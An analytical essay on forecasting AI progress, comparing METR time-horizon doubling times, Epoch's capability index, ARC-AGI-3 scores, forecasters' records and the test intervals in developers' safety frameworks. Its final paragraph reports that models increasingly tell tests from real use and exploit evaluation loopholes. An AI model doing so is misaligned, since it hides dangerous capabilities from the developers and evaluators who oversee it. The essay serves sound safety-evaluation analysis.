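*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives three doubling times for the same measure, depending on where the fit begins. The table shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month, at each doubling time, starting from 12 hours in early February 2026. That increase takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8 doublings.

| Models included | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Date |
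|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 750 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 500 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 340 days | January 2027 |

The forecasts differ by more than a year, and the gap widens as they extrapolate further. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the slowest and fastest rates give dates about 800 days apart.

The doubling time shortens steadily as the fit drops older models, which is the sign of a changing slope described in the section on broken power laws. This suggests preferring the recent rate, but that rate also rests on the least data. If releases are evenly spaced, halving the period halves both the number of points and their spread, which makes the standard error of the fitted line's slope 2.8 times as large. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, so a forecast of 500 days becomes a range of about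 410 to 610 days. METR gives no interval for the rate since 2024.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. METR's January update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 from 109 to 89, although the models hadn't improved. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR also changed its testing software and measured fewer models, but found that the software made little difference. It thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

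In March, METR corrected a mistake in the fit. The software had penalised large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). This tended to raise the 50% horizon of strong models and lower that of weak ones. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

A 20% error in the latest horizon is only about a third of a doubling, so it moves the 167-hour forecast by one or two months. It also means the January doubling times were slightly too short. The models since 2024 span about six doublings, so if the top of that range falls by 20% and the bottom stays the same, an 89-day doubling time becomes about 94 days. Both effects are much smaller than the effect of changing the starting year.

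METR fits an exponential because it matched the data on models up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend did. METR rejects a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. Estimating the ceiling of a reinforcement-learning run raised the same difficulty. An exponential avoids this difficulty by assuming that there is no ceiling, but data from before any slowdown can't test that assumption.

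### The ceiling of the task set

METR can estimate a model's 50% horizon precisely only if it has tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. None of the tasks took people more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it reaches one work month (167 hours) in 650 days from the low end of that interval and in 175 days from the high end. That range is wider than the one produced by the choice of fitted period.

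With so little data on failures at long tasks, the fitted curve depends heavily on results from short ones. METR showed this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon came out at 9 hours instead of 12. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% later.

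A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. Without the public tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this removed five research-engineering problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects noise in the estimate. The task lengths are also uncertain. METR finds that most individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true length, and most expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the Opus 4.6 estimate by 25 to 40%, although METR considers that range very uncertain.

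When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. In November, it extended its evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

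The update allows a rough check of the three forecasts. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Astra came out in September 2026, seven months after Opus 4.6. With a starting value of 12 hours, the 196-day doubling time predicts 25 hours by then, the 131-day one 37 hours and the 89-day one 62 hours. If a work week means 40 hours, the middle forecast was closest. This is weak evidence because the figure is second-hand, the tasks have changed, and if the starting value were wrong by a factor of two, one of the other rates would fit better.

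### Higher reliability and real work

A user who needs a model to succeed 80% of the time would have to wait much longer. Raising the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to 167 hours would take 7.2 doublings, or about 630, 940 or 1,410 days at the three rates. It is reasonable to assume the same doubling times because METR reports similar trends at 50% and 80%. But both horizons come from one curve with two constants, and METR (2026) notes in a January discussion of the measure's limitations that getting better at tasks a model only sometimes completes can lower its 80% horizon.

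Bengio and colleagues similarly say that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour by early 2026, up from under 10 minutes a year before. A threefold rise in a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 230 days.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author Ramez Naam argues that the benchmark trend badly overstates what models can do at work. He uses data that Google and OpenAI published on their own staff's use of AI. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolating from the benchmarks gives horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

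Part of that gap arises because the two estimates measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the gap with OpenAI shrinks to a factor of about 3.3, or less than two doublings. Naam considers the mismatch far too large for that explanation alone. He also says it is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

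Whether real work is falling behind seems to depend on the reliability level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the estimated success of its agents on research tasks of two lengths:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling time of five months, fairly close to the benchmark trend. The same two curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so the agents barely improved at that success rate. These estimates are rough, because two points fix the curve's two constants exactly and so can't test whether it fits, and because 16 minutes lies well outside the measured ranges. But they show how Naam and the trend's defenders could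 both read the same data correctly.

Single rates also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A forecast for "AI research" that extends the horizon on checkable coding tasks assumes that models will improve at the same rate on the rest of the work.

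### Breaks in capability indices

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that it can compare models too far apart for any single test. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch fitted the best score over time with two straight segments joined at a break, and compared this with a single line. With data up to December 2025, the break fell around April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before the break and about 15 afterwards, a 90% increase in the rate.

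Models released later provide an out-of-sample test. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch measured 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, in September 2026. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at the post-break rate of 15 points a year gives 166. The pre-break rate gives about 158, and a single line from GPT-4 (125.8 in March 2023) to GPT-5, which rises 10 points a year, gives 161. Allowing for a break improved the forecast here, but only because there was more than a year of data after the break.

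Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, close to METR's rate since 2023. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, since the rule was derived from models METR had measured.

Progress also appears to have accelerated at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, is based on internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main result, that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its research, also with wide uncertainty.

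The estimated acceleration is a ratio of two slopes, so an error in either slope affects it. METR notes that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 25% above the measured one, growth would have sped up by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.9. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the frontier. Epoch's index for the best public models shows no matching break, and it rose about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026.

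The answer also depends on which models are in the fit. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that this view is hard to defend once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A single step and a faster trend lead to very different forecasts. Suppose an index was rising by 15 points a year. A one-off step of 7.5 points and a doubling of the slope would give the same value after six months, but a year later they would differ by 15 points, or three doublings of the horizon under Naam's rule.

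Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could speed up other developers. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations anyway.

Even so, several forecasters quickly moved their dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. That naive calculation assumes that faster research makes research faster still, so it compounds an uncertain ratio of slopes. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi also expects rapid progress but questions why anyone's dates should be so sensitive to the exact points on one company's graph. He notes that small changes in an exponential's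 growth rate can dramatically shift the timing of events.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a rapid onset

While the aggregate trends kept their pace in 2026, one benchmark went from almost nothing to a majority score in under six months. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize published these scores for the best model at each date:

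| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

At 14 points a year, Epoch's index would have risen by about seven points over the same period. That increase would have given a forecaster no reason to expect this rise on this test.

Forecasting was easier by July than in March, when there was only one informative score and so no slope to extrapolate. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rose from −5.3 in March to −0.8 in July, or about 1.1 a month. Another six weeks at that rate would give 66% in early September, close to the actual 62.7%. This calculation uses a scale chosen after the scores were known, and the three models come from two developers with different methods. Still, it fits the earlier finding that a few scores above chance can be enough to predict the rest of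 a rise.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that runs a model and manages what it remembers. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. A forecast that a model would first pass 80% in September would therefore be right or wrong depending on the choice of harness, which has nothing to do with training.

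### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how the choice of growth rate affects accuracy. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted how long it would be by the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

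Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. If Astra's reported horizon of a work week is right, the horizon had reached her 80th percentile by September. From the same starting point, METR's later doubling times would have given about 45 hours for the end of the year at the rate since 2023 and 120 hours at the rate since 2024. Cotra was right to adjust for faster progress, but her adjustment covered only a small part of the difference between the rates. A wider upper range would have shown the uncertainty about which rate to use better than a slightly higher median.

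Forecasting panels also seem to have underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). In 2026 it concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The panel's longer-term forecasts can't be checked yet. In a spring 2026 survey that used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence, the median arrival date, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

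Several low forecasts in a row are weaker evidence against a panel of forecasters than they seem, because the same few models raise scores on most benchmarks, so one unexpectedly strong release makes many forecasts wrong at once. A panel that underestimates benchmark scores also does not necessarily underestimate progress elsewhere, because models perform differently on checkable tasks and on work that needs judgment.

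### Testing at intervals

A developer that can't predict when a capability will appear can at least try to notice it early. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable, often by naming capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require.

Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic would test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools, and it aimed for a sixfold safety margin. Under its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with a margin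 to cover the gap between tests.

The margin between the warning level and the danger threshold has to be larger than the growth in effective compute between tests. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 6 units of effective compute and the tests give a warning at 1. A model just below the warning level can grow fourfold before the next test, to nearly 4 units, which is still a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. If the threshold were 3 units, the same growth would take the model past it before the next test.

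For most developers, the calendar rule would apply first. Effective compute would have to grow 256-fold a year to quadruple in three months, while actual training compute grows about fivefold a year. But a fixed number of months covers more progress when progress is fast. In three months, METR's horizon grows 1.4-fold if it doubles every 196 days and 2.0-fold if it doubles every 89 days. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, a three-month interval now allows about as much change as a six-month interval did before.

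ARC-AGI-3 gives an idea of how much warning that allows. If scores rose linearly in log-odds, a developer testing every three months after the March score would have measured about 12% on the first test, and the second would have come around the time of Astra's 62.7%. With a threshold at 50%, the developer would have had one warning, or none if it tested every six months.

Anthropic has since replaced its original rules with version 3.0 of the policy, a comprehensive rewrite built around Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps that has been in force since February 2026. Semafor reported that the new version drops the earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards are inadequate. An early warning gives a developer time to act, but the developer has to state in its framework how it will respond.

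Test results can also understate a model's capability. Bengio and colleagues say that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. A margin measured in compute doesn't account for this, or for a better harness that raises a model's score without further training. To cover both, a developer would have to test with the strongest harness available and test again whenever a better one appears.
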